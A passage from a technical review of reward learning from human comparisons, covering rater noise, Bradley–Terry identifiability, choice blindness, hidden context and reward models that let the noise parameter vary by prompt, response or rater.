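The flips come from a simulation that repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and called the prompt harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Removing the less consistent half of the raters from the pool changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11.3%, compared with drawing from everyone. Drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The published 18.6% seems to be the sum of these two effects, since 28 out of 150 is 18.7%.

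Some flips would happen whichever raters were removed. If 60% of people consider a prompt harmful, most members of a random panel of five will consider it harmful 68% of the time, so two such panels will reach different verdicts 43% of the time. Repeated draws reduce the effect of chance, but Ghafouri and colleagues don't report what happens when a random half of the raters is removed. PluriHarms also has unusually many borderline prompts, where a small shift can change the majority. The reanalysis shows that the choice of raters matters for contested cases, but it doesn't establish that the excluded raters had no stable preferences.

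### When raters defend a choice they did not make

Choice blindness is a failure to notice that someone has swapped your choice for another. In the original experiment, people chose between photographs of faces and then explained their choices. Sometimes the experimenter first handed them the face they had rejected, and they noticed 13% of these swaps at the time. Wu (2026) adapted the experiment to AI feedback in *Aligning to Illusions*.

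Fifty online participants each compared 20 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of comparisons released by Anthropic. After some choices, a new page showed one response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked the participant to justify the choice. On four trials per person, the page showed the rejected response instead. The page never showed the two responses side by side or labeled them A and B.

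Participants detected 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%. One participant had chosen an explanation that linked Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then showed the rival response, which called Lucifer itself a planet, and the participant praised its accuracy. Wu used language models to identify what each justification referred to and then checked the results.

| What the justification referred to | Swaps | Share |
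|---|---|---|
| The swap itself | 18 | 9.0% |
| The response the person had chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| The response on the page | 42 | 21.0% |
| Nothing specific to either | 71 | 35.5% |

In over a third of cases, people defended their original choice without pointing out the swap. Some may have remembered what they chose and hardly read the page. Only 21% of justifications clearly adopted the substitute.

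More importantly, the swap happened after participants had chosen, so an ordinary feedback system would have recorded their choices correctly. Someone could have a stable utility, choose according to it and then forget which of two unfamiliar texts they picked. The share of swaps that went undetected, 91%, is therefore not an error rate for labels. It casts more doubt on written explanations than on labels, and developers sometimes take those explanations as evidence that a rater had a reason for the choice.

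A stronger test would show people the same pair again after the swap. If they returned to their original choice, the swap would have affected only their explanation. If they chose the substitute, defending it would have helped to create the preference. Wu cites earlier experiments in which false feedback about people's choices between faces influenced their later choices, and reversing their answers to political questions shifted their voting intentions. Nobody has yet shown such a lasting effect for comparisons of AI responses.

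Wu also tested how sensitive reward models are to wrong labels, using the HH-RLHF training data instead of the participants' answers. Wu reversed a random share of the 160,800 labels and trained two models, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters. Reversing 16.3% of labels halved the smaller model's average score gap between chosen and rejected responses, while halving the larger model's gap took 32.6%. Accuracy on unaltered test pairs hardly changed at first. For the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed and by 4.5 points with 30%.

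The Bradley–Terry formula explains why. Reversing a random share f of labels changes a choice share p into

p × (1 − 2f) + f

With f = 10%, a share of 73.1% becomes 68.5%, and the estimated gap shrinks from 1 to 0.78. But the share stays above 50% as long as fewer than half the labels are reversed, so the order of the responses doesn't change. Random reversals therefore have much the same effect as lowering β everywhere.

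Reversals did more damage when they were concentrated on close pairs. When Wu reversed the 30% of labels with the smallest score gaps, the signal nearly disappeared, whereas reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. Raters are most likely to be unsure about close pairs, but a rater who guesses will reverse only about half of those labels, so this test is harsher than ordinary uncertainty. It is closer to a case where some feature of the wording or layout consistently leads raters to the wrong answer.

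### Telling four cases apart

Two tests can help separate the possibilities. One is to ask raters for the same comparison in two contexts that should be equivalent. The other is to improve A slightly in a way raters care about, such as correcting an error, and see whether they choose it more often. In the table, A's utility starts 1 point above B's in the first context, the correction raises A's utility by 1 point, and β is 1 unless stated otherwise.

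| Case | A's share, first context | A's share, second context | After the correction, first context | After the correction, second context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable utility, fixed noise | 73.1% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 88.1% |
| Stable utility, varying noise (β = 0.5 in the second context) | 73.1% | 62.2% | 88.1% | 73.1% |
| Utility that depends on context (B is 0.5 ahead in the second context) | 73.1% | 37.8% | 88.1% | 62.2% |
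| No utility | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

As with changes over time, the majority can reverse if the utility changes but not if only the noise does. If each label came from a different, independent rater, a developer would need about 290 labels per context to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall to 62.2% at the 5% significance level, but only about 30 to detect the fall to 37.8%. A developer running a small test can therefore detect a large reversal but miss a substantial change in noise.

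An even split between A and B doesn't show whether people value them equally or are guessing. To tell which, researchers need to correct a flaw in A and ask again. Someone who values A and B equally will then choose A more often, while someone with no underlying utility will keep guessing. The correction should be small and concern something already at issue, since a glaring change might give the person an opinion they did not have before. Researchers also need repeated answers from the same people, because an even split could come from two groups with firm and opposite views.

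The third case is the hardest to establish. A default that adds 1.5 to the log-odds of choosing B in the second context produces the same four percentages without any change in the utilities. So could a change in the person's views if the contexts were weeks apart, so both contexts should appear in the same session, in random order. The experimenter could then show each person their two answers and both wordings. Someone who corrects one of the answers probably made a mistake under that wording. Someone who stands by both, and explains why the difference between the contexts matters, gives the developer a reason to treat the context as part of what that person values.

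## What comparison labels alone cannot reveal

Showing raters their own conflicting answers takes time, and many developers have only a file of labels. Suppose that every rater does have a stable utility for each response and that, as in the attention formula, the log-odds of choosing A over B are

log-odds = η + β × [u(A) − u(B)]

where η is the default. However many labels a pair has, they provide only one number, the log-odds, and the right-hand side has three unknowns. For example, a choice share of 73.1% corresponds to log-odds of 1, which could arise in any of these ways:

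| Utility gap | β | Default | Share choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 73.1% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% |
| 0 | any value | 1 | 73.1% |
| −1 | 1 | 2 | 73.1% |

A is slightly better in the first row, much better in the second, no better in the third and worse in the fourth. How much this ambiguity matters depends on how β and η vary across the dataset.

### When β varies only by prompt

Without defaults, a β that is the same for every pair only rescales the scores. If β differs between prompts but is the same for all pairs of responses to one prompt, each prompt's ranking is still correct, because a single positive number multiplies all its gaps. But gaps on different prompts are no longer comparable. If the true gap between the better and worse response is 1 on each of two prompts, with β = 2 on the first and β = 0.5 on the second, the fitted gaps are 2 and 0.5. At λ = 1, training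 multiplies the better response's relative odds by 7.4 on the first prompt and only 1.6 on the second, and no single λ corrects both. The trained system therefore improves most where raters find the responses easy to judge, even if the harder prompts matter just as much.

Raters also never compare a response to one prompt with a response to another. A graph with a dot for each response and a line between every two that raters compared therefore splits into separate pieces, at least one for each prompt. Adding a constant to all the scores in one piece doesn't change the predicted outcome of any comparison the raters made. A reward model can still link the pieces by using the same parameters for every response. *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model with Parametric Multivariate Utility* (2026) points out that such a model can be identifiable even when the graph is disconnected,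 meaning that unlimited data would determine its parameters.

A reward model that shares parameters across prompts can rank responses wrongly if β differs between prompts. Suppose each point of accuracy adds 1.5 to the true reward and each point of warmth adds 1. On medical prompts, β is 0.5 and the responses in each pair differ by one point of accuracy. On casual prompts, β is 2 and they differ by one point of warmth. The log-odds are 0.75 and 2, so the model learns to give warmth more weight than accuracy. It can then score a warm response above an accurate one that has a higher true reward. The guarantee that each prompt's ranking survives therefore holds only if the model estimates each prompt's scores from that prompt's comparisons alone.

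### The cycle condition

When β varies between pairs of responses to the same prompt, there may be no set of scores that fits all the log-odds. Xing proves that scores can exactly reproduce the log-odds if and only if the log-odds add up to zero around every loop of comparisons.

The zero sum is the product rule written in log-odds, so log-odds computed from Bradley–Terry scores always add up to zero around a loop. Conversely, if every loop adds up to zero, a developer can give one response a score of 0 and find any other response's score by adding the log-odds along a path between them. The choice of path doesn't change the score, because any two paths between the same responses form a loop.

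The condition only restricts data that contain loops. In a connected graph, the number of independent loops is the number of compared pairs minus the number of responses, plus one. Four responses compared in all six pairs give three independent loops, and the graph behind Xing's test of Chatbot Arena votes has 43. But in a typical reward dataset each response appears in a single comparison, so there are no loops. A Bradley–Terry model with a free score for each response can then fit any choice shares exactly, as long as none is 0% or 100%, so a perfect fit is no evidence that β is constant.

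### Three correct majorities and a wrong ranking

Xing gives an example in which the majority favours the better response in every pair, but the fitted ranking is wrong. Responses A, B and C have utilities 2, 1 and 0. There are no defaults, and raters see each pair equally often. ε is a small positive number.

| Pair | True gap | β | Log-odds in the labels | Gap between fitted scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
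| A over B | 1 | ε | ε | −2ε/3 |
| A over C | 2 | ε/2 | ε | 8ε/3 |
| B over C | 1 | 5ε | 5ε | 10ε/3 |

Going from A to B to C and back to A, the log-odds add up to ε + 5ε − ε = 5ε rather than zero, so no set of scores fits all three pairs. When log-odds are small, maximum likelihood is nearly the same as least squares, which spreads the excess of 5ε equally over the three pairs, so each fitted gap misses its target by 5ε/3. For A over B, this changes the gap from ε to −2ε/3, which reverses the order. With C's score set to 0, A gets 8ε/3 and B gets 10ε/3.

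The result doesn't depend on ε being tiny. At ε = 0.4, raters choose A over B 59.9% of the time, A over C 59.9% and B over C 88.1%. Solving the likelihood equations exactly gives A a score of 0.98 and B a score of 1.11.

This might happen if A is a correct but technical answer, B is a plainer answer that is slightly less complete, and C is a copy of B with a mistake in it. Raters easily spot the mistake when they compare B with C, but they struggle to compare either with A. B's score rises because it beats C by a wide margin, while A's score falls because it beats C only narrowly.

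### How the choice of pairs changes the ranking

Suppose the developer collects w labels on A and B for every label on each of the other two pairs. Least squares now puts less of the excess on A and B, because a miss on that pair costs more. The excess divides in inverse proportion to the weights, 1/w : 1 : 1, so the fitted lead of A over B is

ε − 5ε / (2w + 1)

| Labels on A–B for each label on another pair (w) | Fitted lead of A over B |
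|---|---|
| 0 | −4ε |
| 1 | −0.67ε |
| 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.29ε |
| 10 | 0.76ε |

To this approximation, the ranking becomes correct once raters compare A with B more than twice as often as each of the other pairs. At ε = 0.4, the exact threshold is lower, about 1.4 times. The developer could obtain either ranking from the same raters by changing only how often they see each pair.

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*. In their setup, a language model generates both responses in each pair. If the best Bradley–Terry fit gets even one choice probability wrong, drawing the pairs from some other language model that can produce the same responses, but at different rates, would change the fitted reward gaps.

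In the three-response example, suppose the language model produces A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c. Raters then see the pairs AB, AC and BC at rates proportional to ab, ac and bc. The excess divides among these pairs in the proportions c : b : a, and the fitted lead of A over B is ε − 5cε, so the reward model ranks A above B only if fewer than one response in five is C. As training makes the bad response C rarer, newly collected labels could reverse the order of A and B even though nobody's preferences or β had changed.

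Munos and colleagues propose replacing the reward model with a preference model, which takes both responses and predicts how often people choose the first. It doesn't have to satisfy the cycle condition, so it can reproduce all three shares in the example. With enough data on each pair, its predictions also don't depend on how often raters see that pair. They then look for a way of responding that no alternative beats more than half the time, which in the example is always giving A. But a preference model doesn't explain the choices it predicts. If 59.9% of raters choose A over B, it learns that figure without separating the gap from β.

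### What is missing from the data

In Xing's example, the labels contain the correct order. Without defaults, the majority in each pair always favours the response with higher utility, so a developer could read the ranking from the three majorities. The error comes from fitting the log-odds with one score per response. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) cite a result by Hollender and Kraiczy in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, which shows that suitably reweighting the Bradley–Terry loss can make the fit agree with pairwise majorities.

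No reweighting can recover the sizes of the utility gaps, though. Suppose the log-odds are 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 2 for A over C, which satisfies the cycle condition. The utilities of A, B and C might be 2, 1 and 0 with β = 1 throughout, or they might be 10, 1 and 0 with β equal to 1/9, 1 and 1/5 for the three pairs. Both accounts give the same probability for every label.

Defaults make the order of the utilities uncertain too. Xing shows that with suitable defaults, any utilities and any non-negative values of β can reproduce any choice shares strictly between 0% and 100%. The default η needed for each pair is the observed log-odds minus β times the proposed utility gap. Utility, β and defaults are therefore not identifiable from labels alone.

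More labels only make the estimate of the log-odds more precise. A prior, which describes how plausible different values are before seeing the data, can select among the combinations that fit the labels, but the labels still can't distinguish them. Suppose the labels on a pair establish log-odds of 1, there is no default, and only two combinations fit: a gap of 2 with β = 0.5, and a gap of 0.5 with β = 2. A developer who initially thought the first was four times as likely as the second will still think so after a million labels. In most estimation problems the prior matters less as data accumulate, but here its influence stays constant.

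Making a reward model larger adds no information about β. Dong and colleagues add that a more detailed model can expose conflicts that a coarse one hides. They split a reward model's excess loss, which measures how far its predictions are from the true choice shares, into two parts. One comes from treating different responses as the same. The other, the agreement cost, comes from forcing the remaining differences into a single score.

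In their example, the first response beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each two-thirds of the time. A model that can't tell the first response from the third must predict an even split between them, even though the third wins two-thirds of the time. A model that gives each response its own score doesn't have to predict an even split, but it still can't fit all three shares. The log-odds add up to 3 × log 2, or about 2.1, around the loop, while differences between scores must add up to zero.

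In tests on synthetic data and three real preference datasets, Dong and colleagues found that total loss was often lowest for representations of intermediate size. The rise in loss beyond that size probably reflects limited data or limits on the fitting method, because with unlimited data and no restriction on how the model turns features into scores, a larger model could ignore the extra detail and do at least as well as a smaller one. The result still supports the claim that a larger model cannot remove inconsistencies in the labels.

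### Assumptions that recover part of the answer

To separate utility, β and defaults, a developer must assume something about how they vary. The assumption is easiest to justify for a default that the developer can randomise. Suppose raters choose A over B 75% of the time when A is on the left and 60% when it is on the right. If position only adds η to the log-odds of choosing the left-hand response, the log-odds of choosing A are βΔ + η = 1.10 on the left and βΔ − η = 0.41 on the right, where Δ is A's utility minus B's. Their average is βΔ = 0.75, and half their difference is η = 0.35.

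*Deep Ranking with Heterogeneous Effects* (2026) proves a more general result for models that combine a score for each item with the effects of other variables. The scores and effects can be identified separately if, among other conditions, the other variables vary independently from one comparison to the next. Position can vary this way, but polish can't, because a polished response stays polished in every pair. Randomisation removes η but leaves the product βΔ.

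To split that product, the developer needs a unit of value that stays the same when β changes. *Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates* (2026) describes the common approach of fixing the effect of one measured variable at 1. Within a single context, this only sets the unit, but using it across contexts assumes that the variable matters equally to raters in all of them. For example, suppose the responses come with prices, and an extra dollar changes the log-odds of choosing a response by 2 on simple questions and by 0.5 on technical ones. If a dollar matters equally to raters in both cases, β is four times as high on the simple questions. If raters care less about money when a question is technical, that conclusion is wrong. The developer can't tell from the labels alone which is true.

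A developer may instead assume that β varies only because some responses share errors. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) studies this case with normally distributed errors whose spreads and correlations can take almost any values. It proves that comparisons of two responses cannot determine the correlations, but choices of the best of three can.

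When all responses are equally good, every pair splits 50/50 whatever the correlations between errors, so the labels give no information about those correlations. When the utilities differ, each pair reveals only the utility gap divided by the spread of the difference between the two errors. For n responses, even after fixing the overall unit, the model has n − 2 more unknowns than there are pairs, which means one extra unknown for three responses and eight for ten.

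Choices among three options supply the missing information. Suppose A, B and C are equally good and their errors have the same spread. If all the errors are independent, people choose each option a third of the time. If the errors of B and C have a correlation of 0.9 and A's error is independent of both, people choose A 44.9% of the time and B and C 27.5% each. B and C split choices between them, much as the two Beethoven recordings do in Debreu's example.

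The proof also covers responses of unequal quality. Once the pair shares are known, the chance that one response beats both of the others determines how its leads over them are correlated. The spreads of the three differences behave like the sides of a triangle whose angles are fixed by the correlations. These angles determine the triangle's shape but not its size, so the data determine the ratios between the spreads. Multiplying each pair's standardised gap by its spread then gives the utilities, up to a single unit of measurement.

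This solves the non-identification problem, but the solution depends on the assumed source of the variation. The correlated-error model has no term for attention, and raters may give each response less attention when they read three than when they read two. If the third response also changes how people value the first two, as some experiments on context suggest, the three-way choices no longer reflect the same utilities and errors as the pairwise choices.

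### Hidden context and Borda counts

The assumptions so far describe people with the same utilities. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) considers the wider problem of hidden context, which is anything that affects a label but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the rater is, what instructions they followed or what day it was. Ordinary random error also counts, since the model never observes it.

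If raters see all pairs equally often, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by their Borda count, which is the average probability that a response wins against the others. This is because the maximum likelihood fit makes each response's predicted average win rate equal its actual average win rate. A higher score always means a higher predicted rate, so the scores and the actual rates have the same order.

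The Borda count explains Xing's reversal. At ε = 0.4, A wins 59.9% of the time against both rivals. B wins 40.1% against A and 88.1% against C, an average of 64.1%, so B gets the higher score despite losing to A more often than not. Munos and colleagues show that when a language model supplies the responses at unequal rates, the fit still matches average win rates, but with each rival weighted by how often it appears.

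Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted order, which follows Borda counts, matches the order by average utility across contexts if the deviations from that average are independent and have the same distribution for every response. The result excludes some unusual distributions. Differences in taste often make the distributions differ between responses, because some responses divide people more than others.

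"Distributional Preference Learning" gives the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Suppose the information lowers utility by 1 point for 80% of users and raises it by 20 points for the other 20%. Its average value is 3.2 points, but only 20% of labels favour it, so the reward model scores it below the alternative. If the benefit were 2 points instead of 20, the average would be −0.4 and the low score would be right. Both populations produce identical labels when everyone picks the response they prefer. The paper proves more generally that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons with hidden context, even with unlimited data.

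Borda counts also give raters a reason to misreport. A rater who wants A to win and sees B as its main rival can vote against B even when B is up against something worse. Small changes in the mix of raters can also change the outcome. Munos and colleagues describe three nearly equal groups whose pooled preferences form a cycle. A system trained on a fitted reward always gives the same response, but that response can switch when one group grows from just under a third of the population to just over. Their alternative gives each response about a third of the time in either case.

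Siththaranjan and colleagues looked for effects of hidden context in HH-RLHF, where raters judged some pairs on helpfulness and others on harmlessness. They trained one reward model on each kind of label and a third on both, with no information about which question the raters had answered. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The helpfulness model scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 52.4% of the prompts, the harmlessness model for 3.7% and the combined model for 25.1%. On ordinary prompts, the combined model predicted which response raters found more helpful 68.2% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the helpfulness model and 49.5% for the harmlessness model.

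The combined model's results lie between those of the other two, as expected from pooling answers to two different questions. The experiment doesn't test the Borda formula itself, because a neural network trained on a limited set of pairs meets neither of the theorem's main conditions. The hidden context was also easy to identify here because the developers knew which question each rater had answered, but it would be much harder to record how a rater interpreted the word "helpful".

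### When the model of the rater is slightly wrong

No model of human choice will be exactly right, so it matters how much harm a small error can do. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan study this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) for demonstrations, where a computer infers what people want from their actions. They assume that the correct model of the person would identify the reward.

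One theorem applies when the possible actions form a continuous range. For any dataset and any assumed model of behaviour, one can construct a hypothetical person who acts almost exactly as the model predicts, but whose reward the model gets badly wrong. The squared error in the inferred reward is more than half its largest possible value.

The construction changes the person's behaviour only in tiny intervals around the actions in the dataset. In one example, a person with a particular kind of reward is a billion times more likely to act within such an interval than the model predicts. The interval is so narrow that the person's overall behaviour barely changes, but an action inside it is overwhelming evidence about their reward that the assumed model doesn't capture. Hong and colleagues think such people are unlikely to exist. The construction also doesn't carry over directly to comparisons,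 because a choice between two responses has no tiny intervals where the model could be very wrong while remaining accurate overall.

Their second theorem gives a bound:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model of behaviour

Model error is a standard measure of how far the model's predicted probabilities are from the true ones. The constant c measures how quickly the data become less probable as the reward parameters move away from their best values. The theorem requires c to be positive for both the true behaviour and the assumed model, which rules out the adversarial construction. Roughly, this requirement means that making an option more rewarding must never make the person less likely to choose it.

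A comparison is simple enough that we can work out the bound for it. For a pair near an even split, c is about β²/4. If the developer overlooks a small default δ, the error in the model is about δ²/8, and the bound on the squared error in the inferred gap becomes δ²/β². The actual error is δ/β, so the bound is tight. A default of 0.05 changes an even split to only 51.2%, but it shifts the inferred gap by 0.05 at β = 1 and by a full point at β = 0.05. Small errors in the model of the rater therefore distort the inferred gap most on pairs that raters find hard to judge.

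Small errors can also add up. If only a chain of 20 comparisons links A to Z, and a default of 0.1 favours the earlier response in each, the fitted gap between A and Z is too large by 2.

Hong and colleagues also tested their theory on a video game in which players land a spacecraft. They trained a program to imitate ten human players, who often crashed because they misjudged gravity. They then inferred the location of the landing pad, using assumed models of the player that ranged from near-perfect play to the imitation. The closer the assumed model was to the imitation, the more accurate the inferred location, and no small error in the model caused a large error in the location. This is encouraging, but the game had only one unknown number, and the data could identify it.

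In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated demonstrators with a range of biases, including short-sightedness and excessive optimism. A learner that treated a biased demonstrator as merely noisy sometimes inferred the reward less accurately than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. A learner that assumed the correct type of bias often did much better, even when it had the strength wrong.

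When the computer had an exact model of the demonstrators' bias, some biased demonstrators revealed more about their reward than perfectly rational ones. In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, a driver who planned seven steps ahead drove in much the same way under all of them, which provided only 0.004 of a possible 1.39 units of information about the reward. A driver who planned three steps ahead drove differently depending on the reward, which provided 0.696 units.

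Noise in comparisons can help show how much better one response is than another. A perfectly consistent rater always picks the better response, whether its reward is higher by 0.5 or by 4. A rater with β = 1 picks it 62.2% of the time in the first case and 98.2% in the second, so the choice share reveals the size of the gap. Chan and colleagues prove that noisy choices can be far more informative than rational ones, provided that the amount of noise is known. They knew it because they programmed the demonstrators themselves. A developer who sees 62.2% in a real dataset can't tell from that share alone whether the gap is 0.5 with β = 1 or 4 with β = 0.125.

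## Reward models that let the noise vary

A developer cannot separate β from the utility gap using comparison labels alone, so letting β vary requires restricting what it depends on or bringing in other information. Early work used coarse categories. Ghosal and colleagues studied in 2022 how β differs between types of feedback, such as comparisons, demonstrations and corrections, according to Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*. Other researchers gave each rater a separate β, or lowered β for questions that looked difficult. Newer methods tie β to the prompt, the rater's background or the answer the rater gave.

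### Changing β or weighting the example

A developer who distrusts a label can lower its β or give it less weight in training. With β inside the likelihood, the loss for one label is

−log σ(β × gap)

where the gap is the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one. With a weight w outside the likelihood, the loss is

−w × log σ(gap)

Suppose 75% of labels on a pair favour A over B. At β = 1, the fitted reward gap between A and B is log 3, or 1.10. At β = 0.5 it is 2.20, because noisier raters would only reach 75% agreement if A were much better. Keeping β = 1 and weighting the loss by 0.5 leaves the gap at 1.10, since halving the whole loss doesn't move its minimum. The weight only matters when the same scores must also fit other labels that imply a different gap.

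For example, a reward model may treat two equally large sets of pairs as having the same reward gap. In the first set, 75% of labels favour the more detailed response, compared with 60% in the second. The second set alone implies a gap of 0.41.

| Treatment of the first set | Fitted gap |
|---|---|
| Same as the second set | 0.73 |
| Weight of 0.5 | 0.62 |
| β of 0.5 | 0.75 |

The weight moves the estimate towards the second set, while the lower β moves it slightly the other way because the first set now implies a gap of 2.20.

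Lowering β and lowering a label's weight are easy to confuse because setting either to 0.5 halves the label's push on the scores when both responses have equal scores. When the scores differ by 2.20, a label that agrees with the difference pushes 2.5 times as hard under the lower β as under the lower weight. A lower β suits a rater who shares everyone else's preferences but expresses them less reliably, while a lower weight suits labels that may reflect something other than those preferences.

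### Noise that depends on the prompt

Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, let the noise vary by prompt:

P(A over B) = σ([r(A) − r(B)] / q(prompt))

Here r is the reward and q is the size of the noise, so β is 1/q. q is restricted to between 1/2 and 2, and its geometric mean over the training prompts must be 1. β can therefore differ by at most a factor of four between prompts. These limits prevent extreme estimates of q but don't separate its effect from that of the reward gaps.

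The extra information comes from raters, who also state how strongly they prefer the chosen response. Khorasani and colleagues turn each statement into a margin, which is the reward gap they expect for a preference of that strength. The loss is then

−log σ((gap − margin) / q)

The margins can supply the missing scale because they are in units of reward. Suppose two comparisons of the same responses have margins of 1 and 3, and we know that (gap − margin) / q is 1 for the first and 0 for the second. Then the gap must be 3 and q must be 2. With only the first comparison, a gap of 2 and q = 1 would fit just as well.

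Khorasani and colleagues prove that known margins identify q for a prompt only if no set of scores, one per response, has those margins as its differences. Margins of 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 2 for A over C fail this condition, because they are the differences between scores of 2, 1 and 0. Margins of 1 for all three pairs meet it. The margins must therefore break the cycle condition that Bradley–Terry log-odds obey.

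The theorem is of little use with real data, because most prompts in the training set have only one pair of responses and no label gives the value of (gap − margin) / q. The researchers instead train a small network to predict q from features of the prompt, which lets them pool information across similar prompts. They split the prompts into five groups. For each group, they train a trial model on the other four and use it to compute the group's gaps. They then fit q to these gaps and the margins, freeze it, and train the final model.

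A prompt tends to get a larger q when the trial model's gap falls short of the strength of preference that raters stated. The shortfall may come from noisy raters or from the trial model's mistakes, and Khorasani and colleagues don't claim that q measures rater noise. They also show that for two prompts whose gaps exceed their margins by the same 0.55, two different values of q can fit better than a single shared one. Differences in the fitted q are therefore not evidence that the noise differs.

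Response length can distort q too. Direct preference optimization measures reward by adding up the log-probabilities of all the words in a response, so prompts whose responses vary more in length can get a larger q even if raters are equally reliable. The researchers' strongest method divides this total by the response's length.

They tested the methods on HelpSteer3, a public preference dataset, with two sizes of the language model Llama. A separate reward model compared each trained model with one trained by ordinary direct preference optimization on responses to 800 prompts, and the table shows how often each trained model won. Both columns use margins, so the difference between them comes from q.

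| Model | Learned q | q fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, no length correction | 55.9% | 50.6% |
| 8 billion parameters, no length correction | 55.8% | 54.8% |
| 8 billion parameters, with length correction | 65.3% | 56.6% |

With the length correction, the 8-billion-parameter model with a learned q also beat its fixed-q counterpart in 57.7% of direct comparisons. The learned q did better in each case, but by only one point for the larger model without the length correction. Each figure comes from a single training run, so we don't know how much the results would vary between runs. The gain also doesn't show that the method corrected for noisy raters, because q could help by changing how training treats prompts that are hard for the model.

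### Noise that depends on the response

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) trains a language model to give each response a probability for every rating on a fixed scale, instead of a single score. The probability of preferring response A to response B is the chance that a rating drawn for A exceeds one drawn independently for B. The Bradley–Terry model is the special case in which the ratings are continuous and follow Gumbel distributions of one fixed shape.

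Letting the noise vary allows choice patterns that the Bradley–Terry model rules out. Suppose A always scores 6, C always scores 5, and B scores 3 or 9 with equal probability. B then beats A half the time and C half the time, but A always beats C. Bradley–Terry's product rule would predict an even split between A and C.

The labels still don't determine the ratings. If A always got an 8 instead of a 6, every choice share in the example would stay the same. An extended version of the method anchors the scale with separate labels that mark responses as good, normal or bad. This raised a 32-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on three benchmarks from 68.5% to 68.9%. The model without these labels also beat several Bradley–Terry reward models, but those were built on different language models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variable noise.

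### Noise that depends on the rater

Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give each rater a separate β for each topic:

log-odds of A over B = β(rater, topic) × [r(A) − r(B)]

A rater might have a high β on legal questions and a low one on music. The reward is a weighted sum of features that a language model extracts from the prompt and response, with the same weights for everyone. The theory assumes the developer knows every β, but in practice the researchers suggest estimating them from each rater's past labels.

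Differences between raters are easier to estimate than differences between prompts, because several raters can judge the same pair. If one rater picks A 75% of the time and another 63.4%, their log-odds are 1.10 and 0.55. If they have the same utilities, the first rater's β is twice the second's. That ratio should then hold for every pair on the same topic, and if it varied, that would suggest their tastes differ. There is no such check for topics, so comparing β between them requires assuming that each feature matters equally on all of them.

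Liu and colleagues use the model to decide which conversations to label and which raters to ask. They report that this estimates reward more accurately than selecting only conversations or only raters. This comparison measures the benefit of choosing data well, not the benefit of letting β vary in an existing dataset.

A later model does not require a developer to know β. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, estimate it from the rater's characteristics:

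β(rater) = ψ₀ + γ₁ψ₁ + γ₂ψ₂ + …

Each ψ is a known characteristic, such as belonging to a certain age group, and the method learns each γ. The term ψ₀ has a fixed coefficient of 1, which sets the unit and lets the method separate β from the rewards. The algorithm alternates between improving the rewards and improving β, holding the other constant each time.

The researchers applied this to 42,306 comparisons they derived from the PRISM ratings, using traits such as age, education, religion and familiarity with language models. β was 0.28 higher for raters aged 55–64 than for the baseline group (95% interval 0.277 to 0.289). If a rater's β would otherwise be 1, this raises the chance of picking a response that scores 1 point higher from 73.1% to 78.3%. Being somewhat familiar with language models raised β by 0.20, but being fluent in English raised it by only 0.01.

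The intervals are probably too narrow. The method treats all the comparisons as independent, but each person supplied roughly 30 of them, and a person who rated four answers to one prompt produced six overlapping pairs.

These figures are also doubtful measures of reliability. The model gives everyone the same reward function, so differences in taste can look like differences in β. Suppose most raters care only about accuracy, a minority care only about warmth, and everyone is equally consistent. If accuracy and warmth are unrelated in the data, the minority's choices look random under a reward that tracks accuracy, and their estimated β is near 0. The model also allows a negative β. Liu and colleagues interpret this as non-expert or adversarial behaviour, but a rater with opposite tastes would produce the same labels. Older raters may be more consistent, or their tastes may just be closer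 to the fitted reward.

In the practical test, the researchers picked the answer with the highest lower confidence bound on its reward instead of the one with the highest estimated reward. This penalises answers whose reward estimates are uncertain. A separate reward model scored the answers picked this way higher on average in 17 of 20 settings. Both selection rules used the same fitted rewards and the same variable β, so the test shows the benefit of penalising uncertainty, not of letting β vary.

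### A language model that looks for cognitive bias

Horter and colleagues set β separately for each label by asking a language model whether the answer reflects a cognitive bias. In one of their examples, the Linda problem, people read about an outspoken philosophy graduate, and most say she is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This can't be true, because everyone who fits the first description also fits the second.

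If D is the judge's estimate of the probability that the chosen answer reflects a bias, then

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

where θ is a threshold and k controls how sharply β falls around it. In the larger of their two experiments, k was 30 and θ was 0.40. β is then 0.998 when D is 0.2, 0.18 when D is 0.45, and 0.002 when D is 0.6, so the formula works almost like a switch.

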